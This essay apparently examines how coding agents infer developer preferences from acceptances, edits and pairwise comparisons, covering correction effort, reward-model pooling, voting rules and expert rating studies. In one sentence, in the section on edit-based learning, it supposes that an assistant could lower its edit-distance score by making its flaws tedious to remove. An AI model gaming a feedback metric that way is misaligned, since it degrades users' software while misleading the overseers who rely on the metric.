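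Any behaviour is compatible with any goal, because one possible planner (a way of turning goals into actions) produces that behaviour whatever the goal is. If a developer always accepts functions that come without tests, they may dislike tests and act on that preference, or they may want tests but never spend more than 20 seconds correcting an agent. They may also want nothing in particular and press "accept" by reflex, or want the worst possible software and consistently fail to get it. All these explanations fit every acceptance, including future ones. Longer logs of the same kind would not help, because the result holds even when the observer knows exactly what the developer would do in every situation.

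Two plausible goals can produce the same behaviour even when they are exact opposites in the situation at hand. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a strong hand. She may want his money and believe she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and believe from his confident play that his hand is even better.

Scientists usually choose the simplest of the explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates a planner and its goal, and found that preferring simpler accounts does not rule out the absurd ones. The reflex account needs almost nothing beyond a description of the behaviour. Reversing both the goal and the planner gives the same behaviour and adds very little length. They conjecture, but do not prove, that a sensible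 account is longer, because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Choosing between explanations that fit a developer's behaviour equally well requires a normative assumption, a belief about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply this assumption. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and they often agree on them.

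The theorem matters in practice, even though nobody will build a coding agent for secret saboteurs. Two modest assumptions, that developers want working software and that they dislike effort, rule out the saboteur. But they don't settle whether a developer dislikes tests or wants them but won't spend 20 seconds asking for them. A company would have to choose between these two accounts, because they call for different agents.

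### The price of a correction

Suppose a developer would spend up to d seconds to remove a flaw from a suggestion, and correcting it would take c seconds. The developer corrects the suggestion only if d is greater than c. If the developer would spend at most 10 seconds on a flaw that takes 20 to correct, the developer leaves it in place and the tool logs the suggestion as a success.

The acceptance therefore shows only that d was at most 20. The code may have been perfect, or it may have had a flaw worth 19 seconds. A correction would have shown that d was more than 20, but not how much more. Both bounds depend on c, which a log of acceptances does not contain.

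Acceptance can therefore rise while quality falls. Suppose an agent makes ten suggestions with shortfalls of 5 to 50 seconds, in steps of 5, and each correction takes 20 seconds. The developer accepts the four suggestions with shortfalls of 20 seconds or less and corrects the other six. A new version of the agent doubles every shortfall and makes larger changes, which take 60 seconds each to correct. The developer now accepts six suggestions. The acceptance rate has risen from 40% to 60%, although every suggestion is twice as bad. The total burden, which is the shortfalls the developer accepted plus the time spent on corrections, has risen from 170 seconds to 450.

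Larger changes usually take more work to correct, because the developer has to find the flaw, understand the code around it and check that the repair has broken nothing else. As agents take on whole features instead of single functions, developers will probably accept somewhat more of their changes even if the quality stays the same. Conversely, an easier way to complain can make an unchanged agent look worse, because developers who can object in one sentence will object to flaws they would never have fixed by hand.

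A similar problem arises when a system learns from the size of users' edits, because users may correct worse work less, as the developer did in the example above. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues studied writing assistants whose users revise a draft before using it. They scored each round by edit distance, a measure of how much text the user changed, and the assistant had to keep the total low. This score captures something that matters to users, but an assistant could also lower it by making its flaws tedious to remove.

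A company could recover much of the missing information by varying c at random. For instance, it could offer some developers a one-click repair that takes 5 seconds. With the first agent, those developers would correct nine suggestions out of ten, while developers facing the usual 20 seconds would correct six, so three of the ten shortfalls must be above 5 seconds and no higher than 20. Repeating this with other repair times would gradually show how the shortfalls are distributed. Asking a small random sample of developers what they would have changed if changing it had taken no time would be cheaper, though they might answer carelessly.

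### Other ways a choice can mislead

Even if corrections took no effort, developers' choices would still be hard to interpret, partly because developers choose only from what the agent offers. If an agent showed Awais two versions of his date tool and neither used pnpm, he would pick one, and the comparison would count in favour of a program he was about to correct. Some studies also require people to choose. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experts to compare pairs of Python programs on a six-point scale with no neutral point. An expert with no preference still had to favour one program, although they could mark the preference as slight.

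The other options can also change how a person sees the one they would otherwise have taken. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a visitor stays for tea at a friend's house, but leaves the next time, when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because the visitor has learned something about the friend. A developer might likewise accept a bug fix shown alone but reject it when the agent also offers to delete the failing test, since the second offer is a reason to distrust the first.

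The order of the options can matter as much as their content. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, describe somebody who receives the files of two job candidates in alphabetical order and picks candidate A because that file is on top, ignoring the contents. An observer would wrongly conclude that A looked better. Another common habit is to take the first option that seems good enough, without judging the rest. Both habits become visible if a tool chooses the alternatives at random, shuffles their order and logs everything it showed. Rubinstein and Salant argue for such richer records in economics, where theorists have usually kept only the set of options and the choice made.

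An edit shows what the user wanted instead, but rarely why. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, an assistant writes a paragraph about the origins of farming and the user turns it into terse bullet points. The user may like bullet points, may have wanted something shorter, or may have been preparing slides. Gao and colleagues say that edits reflect the user's "authentic expectation and preference", but also that edits are difficult to learn from, partly because they don't express the preference directly and can be interpreted in several ways. Code edits are ambiguous too. A developer who renames a variable from "data" to "orders" may find the old name vague, may be following the team's vocabulary, or may need "data" for something else a few lines later.

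The obvious way to learn why a developer prefers one piece of code is to ask. Mokhova and colleagues did this for the choices that experts had marked as slight, and collected written reasons from 26 experts for 514 snippets of code. Stated reasons are not fully reliable either. Some researchers think people often invent the reasons for a preference after forming it. A stated reason is most useful when it leads to a prediction that can be checked against later edits. For example, if the developer really renamed a variable because "data" was vague, they should also rename a variable called "info" in their next project.

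A choice may also reflect a temporary need. Beck discusses the philosopher Johanna Thoma's example of a woman who drinks coffee one day because she prefers the taste and tea the next because she wants to stay calm for an important meeting. Anyone who saw only the second day would conclude that she prefers tea. Similarly, if a developer asks for a whole program in one file so that they can paste it into an email, a coding agent could store a rule against separate files.

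Repeated choices help separate a developer's taste from a project's requirements, provided that they come from different situations and the log describes those situations. Fifty similar edits in one project could reflect either. Mokhova and colleagues also surveyed 25 professional coders, who reported that company or project requirements influenced how much commenting, modularity, complexity and readability mattered. If their answers are typical, a log that doesn't describe the project will often omit the reason for a choice.

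Tastes also change. When Awais switched from Meow to Commander, all his earlier projects became evidence of a preference he no longer had. A system can give more weight to recent choices, but it will then be more likely to treat one unusual day as a change in taste.

A preference that the tool itself created is harder to deal with. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they like the products. Something milder could happen with coding agents. A beginner who has only ever used Vercel, Claude Code's usual choice of host, may later ask for it by name, and the request will look like a taste that the agent has learned to satisfy. This is an argument by analogy, but a company could test it by randomly giving new users different defaults. If users later asked for whichever default they had received, the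 tool would have formed the preference.

Such a test would not settle whether an agent should respect the preference it had formed. Some economists try to separate people's true preferences from the errors in their choices. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* argues that their picture of a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell is problematic. Others believe that people construct many preferences only when asked for them. If this is true of small coding choices, such as whether to put a constant at the top of a file, there may often be no settled taste for a system to discover.

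Even a developer with stable, well-informed taste can't judge problems that nobody can see yet. When they accept a change, d is the shortfall they notice at the time. They may miss a duplicated version number that wastes an hour of a colleague's time months later, and they might never hear about it.

To capture such effects, a company would have to link each accepted change to what followed, such as repairs, reversals and the time that later changes took. Busy parts of a program need more repairs however well they are written, so for a fair comparison the company would also have to choose at random between two acceptable versions at the start. This would be demanding for a working team, and the company may have replaced the model before the results arrive.

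Some users could not judge the code even if all its consequences were immediate. In another example that Beck takes from Thoma, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado. Anyone who inferred that Sam likes wasabi would be wrong about what Sam will eat next. Similarly, a user who cannot recognise a security hole wants safe software and accepts the code believing it is safe. The greater number of vulnerabilities in vibe-coded commits suggests that this matters in practice, although some of those users could presumably have found the problems if they had looked.

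To find out whose acceptances deserve trust, a company could send a random sample of accepted code to security scanners and expert reviewers, then give more weight to users whose decisions agree with the results. Mokhova and colleagues screened their annotators by showing them eight pairs of programs and asking, for example, which had more comments or was more modular. Only people who answered everything correctly could take part. This screening ensures that people can see a difference between two programs, but they may still be unable to predict its consequences.

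### Which errors average out

A company with enough users can average out the noise in individual choices if that noise comes from random slips. Suppose that 60% of developers prefer a compact version of a program to a long one, and that each developer clicks the wrong button 10% of the time. The compact version will then win 58% of the comparisons (54% from people who prefer it and click correctly, plus 4% from people who prefer the other and slip). Slips shrink the majority but do not reverse it, and anybody who knows the rate of slips can calculate the original 60%. The standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in the result, falls from about 5 percentage points with 100 comparisons to about half a point with 10,000.

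Now suppose nobody slips, but one developer in five always takes the top option, like the person with the job files. If the tool always puts the long version on top, the compact one gets 60% of the remaining four-fifths, or 48%. The less popular version wins, and a larger sample only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Shuffling the order turns this systematic error into one that averages out, because the developers who ignore the content then split evenly and the compact version returns to 58%.

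Shuffling does not remove the effect of effort, because a long change is tiring to correct wherever it appears on the screen. In the example with ten suggestions, the developer made no mistakes. A million developers who reasoned the same way would still accept 60% of the worse agent's work and 40% of the better agent's, so a company that watches only its acceptance rate would release the worse one. For the same reason, averaging does not remove the effects of false beliefs that most users share or later problems that most of them overlook.

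Many methods for inferring goals from behaviour assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. Under this assumption, people are more likely to choose better options, and all their mistakes are random. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people also make systematic mistakes, and that repeated suboptimal choices lead these methods to wrong conclusions. If a tired developer repeatedly accepted flawed code, such a method would infer a strong preference for that code.

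The method can account for effort by making the probability of a correction depend on d minus c instead of d alone, where c is the effort of making the correction. c could be estimated from the size of the change or the time that similar repairs have taken. Errors in the estimate of c would then lead to errors in the estimate of d, and an acceptance from someone who never opened the file would still give no information about d. Averaging also treats real differences between people as noise. If 60% of developers want compact code and 40% want it long, averaging treats the minority's choices as mistakes when they reflect a different preference.

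## Combining the choices of many developers

Most companies that train reward models on comparisons combine those comparisons using the same formula, so we can calculate what happens to a minority's preferences.

### One score for everybody

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula in 1952, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls it the most common basis for reward models. Each output has a score r, and the probability that a person prefers output A to output B is:

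P(A preferred to B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2.2 gives 90%. Another textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), explains that training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The formula does not take into account who made each choice.

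Suppose an agent can write a program tersely or with heavy comments. Of its users, 60% choose the terse version nine times in ten, and 40% choose the commented version nine times in ten. The terse version then wins 58% of all comparisons (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). With only two outputs, the fitted difference in scores is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32. Separate fits would give a difference of 2.2 in favour of terse code for the first group and 2.2 against it for the second. The pooled model therefore describes a developer with a slight preference for terse code, which matches none of the actual users. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call this composite a "mythical user" in *Distortion of AI Alignment*.

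An agent that maximises the pooled score always writes terse code, because even a small lead makes that the best choice every time. The agent then matches what its users would have chosen 58% of the time, whereas an agent that knew each user's group could match them 90% of the time. If the agent instead varied its style at random in proportion to the votes, writing commented code 42% of the time, it would match its users only 51% of the time. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, describe the same dilemma for a 51–49 split, where an AI system can either disappoint nearly half of its users every time or disappoint all of them about half the time.

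Collecting more anonymous comparisons, one from each developer, would not reveal the two groups, because a population in which every developer chose terse code 58% of the time would produce the same total. Keeping a user identifier with each comparison would reveal them, provided that each developer makes several comparisons, because the same developers will keep choosing the same side.

### What the votes leave out

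A comparison records which output a developer preferred, but not by how much. Suppose 100 developers compare Awais's date tool with and without its banner. Eighty prefer the banner and would wait an extra second per run to keep it. The other 20 use screen readers, which read the banner aloud character by character and delay them by 20 seconds per run. The banner wins by 80 votes to 20, even though, if each developer runs the tool once, its supporters would wait a total of 80 seconds to keep it and the others lose a total of 400.

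*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. A chatbot trained on these customers' comparisons of responses mentions the grants less often, which is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms the students who need the money.

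People use scales for strength of preference very differently, so asking how strongly they feel is an unreliable remedy. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026), 20 people compared pairs of AI-generated app screens and could mark one as "better" or "much better". One person chose "much better" in 0.17% of judgements and another in 93.67%. Weighting judgements by stated strength would have given the second person far more influence, perhaps only because they used "much better" more readily.

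Majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose three developers rank three layouts for a program: one long file, several small modules, and classes. The first developer ranks them in that order. The second prefers modules, then classes, then the long file, and the third prefers classes, then the long file, then modules. Two of the three prefer the long file to modules, two prefer modules to classes, and two prefer classes to the long file. No set of three scores can reproduce this cycle, because each layout would have to score higher than the next, and the last higher than the first. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three layouts the same score and predicts a 50–50 split for each comparison, although the actual split is 67–33. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), even one person's choices can form a cycle if different attributes decide different comparisons.

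Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what the standard method does in general when people disagree. They call anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context", such as who is choosing or which criterion they have in mind. They proved that, with hidden context, the fitted scores rank outputs in the same order as the Borda count, an old voting rule. In their version, an output's count is its average probability of being chosen over each of the other outputs.

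The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random. It also assumes the model can give any output any score, with a small penalty on large scores so that there is a single best solution. Real training only approximates these conditions. A coding agent's logs contain the pairs the agent offered, which are far from a uniform sample.

An option can lose under the Borda count even when a majority prefers it to every alternative. Suppose the agent can also write a third version, with a comment on every line, and developers always choose according to their rankings. The 60% rank terse code first, commented code second and the every-line version last. The 40% rank commented code first, the every-line version second and terse code last.

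| Version | Against terse | Against commented | Against every-line | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Commented | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| Every-line | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

Terse code beats both alternatives, but commented code has the highest count because it wins every comparison with the every-line version. If the agent had never offered the every-line version, terse code would have won. The alternatives an agent generates can therefore determine which style it learns, even if no developer's preferences change.

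The 60% could get the result they want by lying. If they claimed to prefer the every-line version to commented code, the count for commented code would fall to 0.4 and terse code would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive to misreport is a known weakness of the Borda count. A single developer among millions has little reason to lie, but a company that wants its library to become an agent's default might. Direct preference optimisation is a popular method that trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It has the same aggregation problem, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

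The standard method can still be useful. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that its ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every output. Careless clicking roughly meets this condition, but the banner doesn't, because it affects a few people much more than everybody else. They also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone.

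### Methods that keep one agent for everybody

One alternative is to predict a range of scores for each output instead of a single score. In one version of Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, the model learns a mean and a spread for each output. The probability that a developer prefers output A to output B then depends on the difference between the means, divided by the combined spread. This method doesn't need user identifiers or any other data beyond what the standard method uses.

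They tested the method on comparisons of chatbot answers, half of which raters had judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without telling the model which criterion applied. The share of the variation in scores that came from the answers themselves was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined, so the model had detected the conflict between the criteria. In another version of the method, they judged answers by the low end of each answer's range of scores. On trick prompts, this version preferred the harmful answer 13.4% of the time, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model. Its accuracy on helpfulness was slightly lower, at 66.2% compared with 68.2%.

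A coding agent could treat a wide range as a signal to ask the user, which agents seldom do. But the range doesn't show which version this user wants, or whether developers are firmly split into two groups or many of them clicked carelessly. An agent that always chose by the low end of the range would tend to produce code that nobody hates but that may not please anyone much.

Another approach is to choose the voting rule deliberately. Gölz and colleagues favour maximal lotteries, a rule based on a game in which two players each name an output and the player whose output wins the vote scores the margin of victory. The rule picks outputs at random, in proportions that no opponent can beat on average. In the cycle of three layouts, it would pick each layout a third of the time. In the example with the every-line version, it would always pick terse code, because terse code beats both alternatives.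 Nash learning from human feedback, a training method, applies the same idea to language models.

Gölz and colleagues compared the rules by their worst-case "distortion", the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average satisfaction the rule achieves. The result depends on β, which measures how reliably people choose the output they like more. At β = 5, a person comparing the best imaginable output with the worst would choose correctly 99.3% of the time. By their formulas, maximal lotteries would then always achieve an average within a factor of about 2.5 of the best. No rule that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a better factor when there are many possible outputs. For the Borda count, they could prove only a factor of 6.4, and they showed that its true worst case is larger than 2.5. These limits apply to the least favourable populations, so they do not show how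 much satisfaction current agents lose.

Maximal lotteries need only the rate at which each output beats the others, not users' identities. But they don't help the 40% who want comments, because a single rule can't satisfy users who disagree. The randomness is also awkward in software, because an agent that drew a new layout for every file would break the consistency that makes conventions valuable. It would have to draw once per project and keep the result.

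### Groups, individuals and teams

Serving both camps requires more than one set of scores, and the simplest way to get them is to sort users into groups. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes a procedure that starts with a guess at each group's scores and assigns each user to the group whose scores best predict their choices. It then refits the scores to the new groups and repeats both steps until it converges. A little data per person may be enough when the groups differ widely. In the 60–40 example, once the groups' scores are known, three comparisons from each developer would put about 97% of developers in the right group.

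Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) proved in *MiCRo* that a single Bradley–Terry model always has some error when the population is a mixture of groups, however flexible the model is. Their system learns several scoring functions from ordinary comparisons, then uses about 50 labelled examples per criterion to learn which functions suit a given context. Its average accuracy was 78.3% on one test and 82.2% on another, compared with 76.3% and 65.9% for a single reward model.

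The larger gain is weak evidence about people, because the "groups" were criteria such as clarity and humour, and because the researchers had removed training pairs on which all the criteria agreed. When they trained on a much bigger general dataset instead, a single reward model scored 80.0% on the second test and their system scored 81.1%.

Grouping also scales badly when preferences are independent. A developer who likes terse code may like or dislike classes, and ten such two-way preferences produce 1,024 possible groups. Each group may need its own trained agent as well as its own scores. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), for instance, trains a separate control policy for every group of users.

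Recommender systems have a more compact solution. A film service can describe each film by a few qualities and each viewer by how much they value each quality. For code, the qualities might be something like the amount of commenting or abstraction, and a developer's score for a program would be a weighted sum of them. Ten weights per developer can then cover all 1,024 combinations. The system learns both the qualities and the weights from comparisons, so nobody has to name the qualities in advance. For a new user, it keeps the qualities fixed and estimates only the weights.

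Barreto and colleagues built such a model and tested it on 500 simulated users, each of whom liked or disliked 13 features of a text, such as its length and number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from a new user, the model correctly predicted that user's preferences about 70% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two leading language models of 2024, did no better than chance when given the same ten examples in a prompt. Newer models might do better, and real people are seldom as consistent as these simulated users. The researchers' theory also implies that a few enthusiasts are a poor source of data for such a model, because with a fixed number of raters some error remains however many comparisons each makes. The error shrinks towards zero as the number of raters grows.

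The best-known result for real users has not held up. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reported 71.0% accuracy on PRISM, a collection of chatbot ratings from people in 75 countries, against 62.5% for a pooled model. In November 2026, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues found, in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, that the published code added brackets and quotation marks to the rejected answers but not to the preferred ones, so a model could identify the preferred answer by its punctuation. When they corrected this, accuracy in their replication fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the general reward model the method started from. Bose and colleagues confirmed privately that the bug had affected their published figures.

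Eldagla and colleagues then separated each user's weights into a part shared by all users and a personal part. On a second dataset, Community Alignment, removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, even though half of the users had supplied at least 225 comparisons. On both Community Alignment and PRISM, scores fitted to one user predicted that user's choices no better than scores fitted to another user. On simulated users with opposed preferences, a user's own scores predicted their choices 40 points better than another user's did, so the method can find strong differences where they exist.

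This is relevant to Awais's diagnosis, which implies that a developer's own record should help more than another developer's. But these people were rating chatbot answers, and their tastes in code may differ more. The method also relies on the features of one existing reward model, so it would miss any preferences those features do not capture.

Taste in visual design may be more personal. In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) found that a model trained on one designer's 360 comparisons predicted that designer's choices better than the same model trained on the combined comparisons of 20 designers. Their 2026 study, which seems to use the same 12,000 judgements, tested a system that learned from only eight comparisons per new user. The system represented each new user as a weighted mixture of earlier users, and chose the eight pairs that would best show which earlier users the new user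 resembled. Its accuracy was 62.05%, compared with 61.12% when every earlier user was weighted equally. These data seem to reflect individual taste, but learning it may take hundreds of comparisons.

Peng and colleagues also had 12 new users compare freshly generated screens. The screens their system selected won 60.35% of comparisons, compared with 50.9% for those selected by an automatic judge given the user's written description of their taste. This is encouraging, but the study did not test a version of the system with equal weights, so much of the advantage may have come from the 20 earlier users' pooled judgements rather than from what the system learned about each new user.

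A team could also have its own model, fitted only to its members' comparisons. If nearly everyone on the team agrees, ten comparisons on a question are enough to show it. But a team has hundreds of such questions to settle, and comparisons about folder names reveal little about error handling. Partial pooling needs less data because it starts from a shared model and learns only how the team differs from it. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) does this for individuals, with a small set of personal adjustments on top of shared ones.

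For conventions, even this may be more than a team needs, because a line in a rule file will often do.

Personal and team models take little storage, but using them can take a lot of computation. Peng and colleagues generated 16 candidate screens for each request and kept the highest-scoring one. Doing the same for a feature that takes an agent an hour to build would take 16 hours of agent work. The alternatives are to train the agent separately for each group or to find a way to steer it with the user's weights.

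### Where pooling is enough

Modelling developers separately wastes data when they agree. Barreto and colleagues show that a model which can distinguish users may then need more examples to reach the same accuracy, because it has to learn that the differences between users are unimportant. If nearly everyone dislikes a duplicated version number, one comparison from each of a thousand developers would give a shared model a thousand examples of that preference, while a separate model for each developer would have only one.

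Pooled data is also the only source of information about a new user. In Eldagla and colleagues' test on 60 new users, the shared scores were about 3 percentage points more accurate than the general reward model, which was as large a gain as for users whose data had been used in training. Adding a personal part based on five comparisons made the predictions 1.2 points worse, because it fitted the noise in those choices. Guidance pooled across developers also did best in an experiment with coding agents.

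A sensible design would start with pooled scores and depart from them only when a user's own choices give enough evidence. How often it should depart from them depends on how much competent people disagree, and studies have found that experts disagree a good deal about both code and design. Pooling is least suitable for conventions. An agent cannot learn from other companies' comparisons that Google forbids exceptions in C++, and those comparisons might well count against the rule.

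### Whose choices count

Any pooled model gives some people more influence than others, even if nobody decides how much. Suppose 50 heavy users of an agent each supply 200 comparisons and 950 light users each supply four. If 80% of the heavy users and 40% of the light users prefer terse code, terse code wins 69% of the comparisons, but only 42% of users prefer it. Eldagla and colleagues' method weights users by how much data they supply, while Bose and colleagues' gives each user the same total weight. In this example, an agent would learn to write terse code under the first method and the opposite style under the second.

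Giving each user equal weight seems fairer if the aim is to please users, and Barreto and colleagues' theory gives a statistical reason to prefer many raters to a few prolific ones. A company could argue that heavy users deserve more influence because they spend more hours working with the agent's code. But a company that counts every comparison equally gives heavy users that extra influence without having argued for it.

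No single weight for a developer's expertise suits every choice. An expert's judgement should outweigh a beginner's on whether code is safe, but a beginner knows better how many comments a beginner needs to follow it. Beginners also improve, so a style that suits them this month may irritate them next year.

People who opt out of data collection have no influence. Developers of confidential software, such as those at banks or hospitals, are presumably more likely to opt out, and their preferences about logging or error handling may be unusual. A company can give extra weight to similar users who still share their data, but it can't recover hospitals' preferences this way if every hospital opts out.

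### More uniform software

Pooling also turns small majorities into near-universal defaults. Gölz and colleagues note that, without a limit on how far training can move a model, all of its output shifts to the Borda winner. Companies normally penalise moving far from the original model, which preserves some variety, but a weaker penalty preserves less. Ong found that Claude Code named the same hosting company in all 86 answers, which shows how complete a default can be, but is not evidence that pooled preferences caused it.

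Such a default can also perpetuate itself. Once an agent stops writing commented code, users can no longer choose it over uncommented code, so the company would not notice if their tastes changed. Generating a small share of outputs in less popular styles would let the company keep collecting these comparisons, but it would annoy some users.

Uniform code helps programmers who change jobs or read a stranger's project, because the patterns are familiar. Google values having one answer to a question of style for the same reason. If terse and commented code are about equally good, the industry may lose little by settling on one of them.

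The loss is greater in visual design, because a company often wants its site to look different from its competitors' sites. Pairwise comparisons would not reveal this loss, because users judge each pair separately, and overused italics look fine on any one page.

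## Rating studies: how far experts agree on good code and good design

Pooling data from many developers works best where they agree, so its value depends on how often competent people disagree about working software. Researchers can measure this by showing several people the same two programs or designs and asking each which they prefer. Everyone sees the same options and nobody has to correct anything, which removes several of the distortions that make logs of real work hard to interpret.

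### Four ways to vary a program that works

Mokhova and colleagues assembled 2,944 pairs of short Python programs. The programs in each pair solve the same problem but differ on one of four axes. Commenting is the share of lines that are comments. Modularity is the number of separate functions and modules relative to the program's length. Complexity is how quickly running time and memory use grow as the input gets larger. Readability is a score calculated from surface features such as average line length and the number of loops.

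People wrote both programs in the complexity and readability pairs. For commenting and modularity, the researchers had CodeGemma-7B, a small language model, write high-scoring versions of existing low-scoring programs, then checked those versions by hand. In one pair, both programs generate Fibonacci numbers. The original has one short comment. The model's version has comments explaining almost every line, including one about summing the previous two numbers directly above the line that sums them. Two of the three experts who rated this pair preferred the original, and the third strongly preferred the model's version. The first two may dislike comments in general, or only comments that repeat the code.

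The 73 experts had computer science degrees and a background in software engineering. For each pair, they read the problem, both programs and a label explaining how the programs differed. They then gave a rating from 0 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B). Three experts rated each pair, and their ratings differed from one another by 1.74 points on average.

Two people who each picked a number from 0 to 5 at random would differ by 1.94 points on average. By that benchmark, the experts agreed only slightly more than chance. Their ratings differed most on commenting, by an average of 1.93 points, and least on readability, by 1.49.

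The benchmark is rough because real ratings are not spread evenly over the scale. Random ratings would differ by an average of 1.25 points if the experts had used only the four middle values, and by 2.5 points if they had used only the two extremes, assuming they used each value equally often. Mokhova and colleagues deliberately left out the usual statistics that correct for this because they did not want to treat a subjective question as having a correct answer. But those statistics don't assume a correct answer, and without them it is hard to say how far the experts were from chance.

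The experts' written reasons suggest that some of the disagreement was about facts rather than taste. In one pair rated for complexity, both programs find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One expert slightly preferred the faster program because a large input would make the other call itself too many times, while the other two experts preferred the slower one. Which is better depends on how large the inputs will be, which the problem did not specify. In another pair rated for complexity, an expert defended the more complex program because its comments were "much more precise", so even ratings on a single axis can reflect other qualities.

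### How language models judged the same pairs

Mokhova and colleagues also tested 13 language models. Each model chose between two descriptions, such as minimal and extensive commenting, and then, in a separate conversation, between two programs, one fitting each description. A model that chose at random would pick the program that fit its stated preference half the time. GPT-5 mini picked it in 25% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 27% and Gemini 3 Flash in 35%, so all three usually chose against their stated preference.

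Qwen3-8B, one of the smaller models that seemed far more consistent, was choosing by position. It matched its stated preference 90% of the time, but when the researchers swapped the order of the options, it never chose the same one again. GPT-5 mini chose the same option in 63% of swapped cases, Gemini 3 Flash in 55% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%.

The researchers conclude that models struggle to recognise what a stated preference looks like in code. That would be a serious problem for a personalised agent, which has to apply rules like "comment sparingly" when it writes programs. But some of the contradictions may have a less worrying explanation. A model might prefer modular code in general but not for a ten-line program, much as Claude Code wrote Awais's date tool without any of the structure he wanted. The experts might have contradicted themselves too, but they never took this test because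 they always saw the descriptions and the programs together.

In a second test, five of the models rated the pairs on the experts' scale. Most chose the extremes far more often than the experts did. GPT-5 mini's overall mix of ratings was closest to the experts', with a divergence of 0.12 on a measure where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was next at 0.28. On individual pairs, however, GPT-5 mini's ratings differed from the experts' mean by 1.85 points on average, more than those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.49) or Qwen3-Coder-30B (1.25). GPT-5 mini gave strong and weak preferences in roughly the right proportions, but often for the wrong programs.

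The experts' 1.74 is the distance between two individuals, whereas each model's figure is its distance from the mean of three people, which tends to lie near the middle of the scale. A lower figure for Qwen3-Coder therefore doesn't show that it agrees with experts better than they agree with each other. If all the ratings were random and evenly spread, two raters would differ by 1.94 points on average, but a rater would be only 1.65 points from the mean of three others. A program that always answered "slightly prefer A" would be 0.89 points from that mean. A fair test would compare each expert with the mean of the other two, and each model with the mean of the same two.

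Rank correlation measures whether two sets of ratings put the pairs in a similar order, so it is harder for a model to improve it by giving ratings near the middle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest correlation with the experts, at 0.45. This suggests that the experts' ratings were not entirely random, because no model could predict random ratings.

The study's examples of bad judgement by GPT-5 mini are less clear-cut than they appear. In one, the model strongly preferred a bubble sort to a merge sort, which is normally much faster on long lists. Its stated reason was that this merge sort kept removing the first item of a list, which in Python means moving all the others. That is correct, although the merge sort would probably still be faster on a long list. The published scores suggest that two of the three experts also preferred the bubble sort.

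All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were their makers' smaller, cheaper models, so the results are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026. The findings on how much experts disagree should stay relevant for longer.

### Twenty people and 600 pairs of screens

The best data on interface design come from two studies by Peng and colleagues, *DesignPref* and its 2026 successor. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro generated four versions of each of 100 mobile screens. Each screen's versions form six pairs, and twenty people judged all 600 pairs, making 12,000 judgements. The two papers appear to use the same judgements, but they describe the raters differently. *DesignPref* describes them as professional designers with at least a year's experience. The later paper describes a range from students who had taken one introductory course to people who did design work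 in their jobs.

Two raters chose the same screen 62.4% of the time. Since two people tossing coins would agree half the time, researchers usually report a statistic that corrects for chance, such as Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The observed disagreement is 37.6% and the expected disagreement is about 50%, so alpha is 1 − 0.376/0.5, or about 0.25. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A common rule is to draw no conclusions from ratings, even tentative ones, unless alpha is above 0.667. That rule suits questions with a right answer, where disagreement means somebody is wrong, but in a study of taste the disagreement may itself be the finding.

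In *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (2026), 17 people with a design background compared websites that one model had built from the same prompt. Their agreement was similarly low, with an alpha of 0.308 for the pairs that several of them judged.

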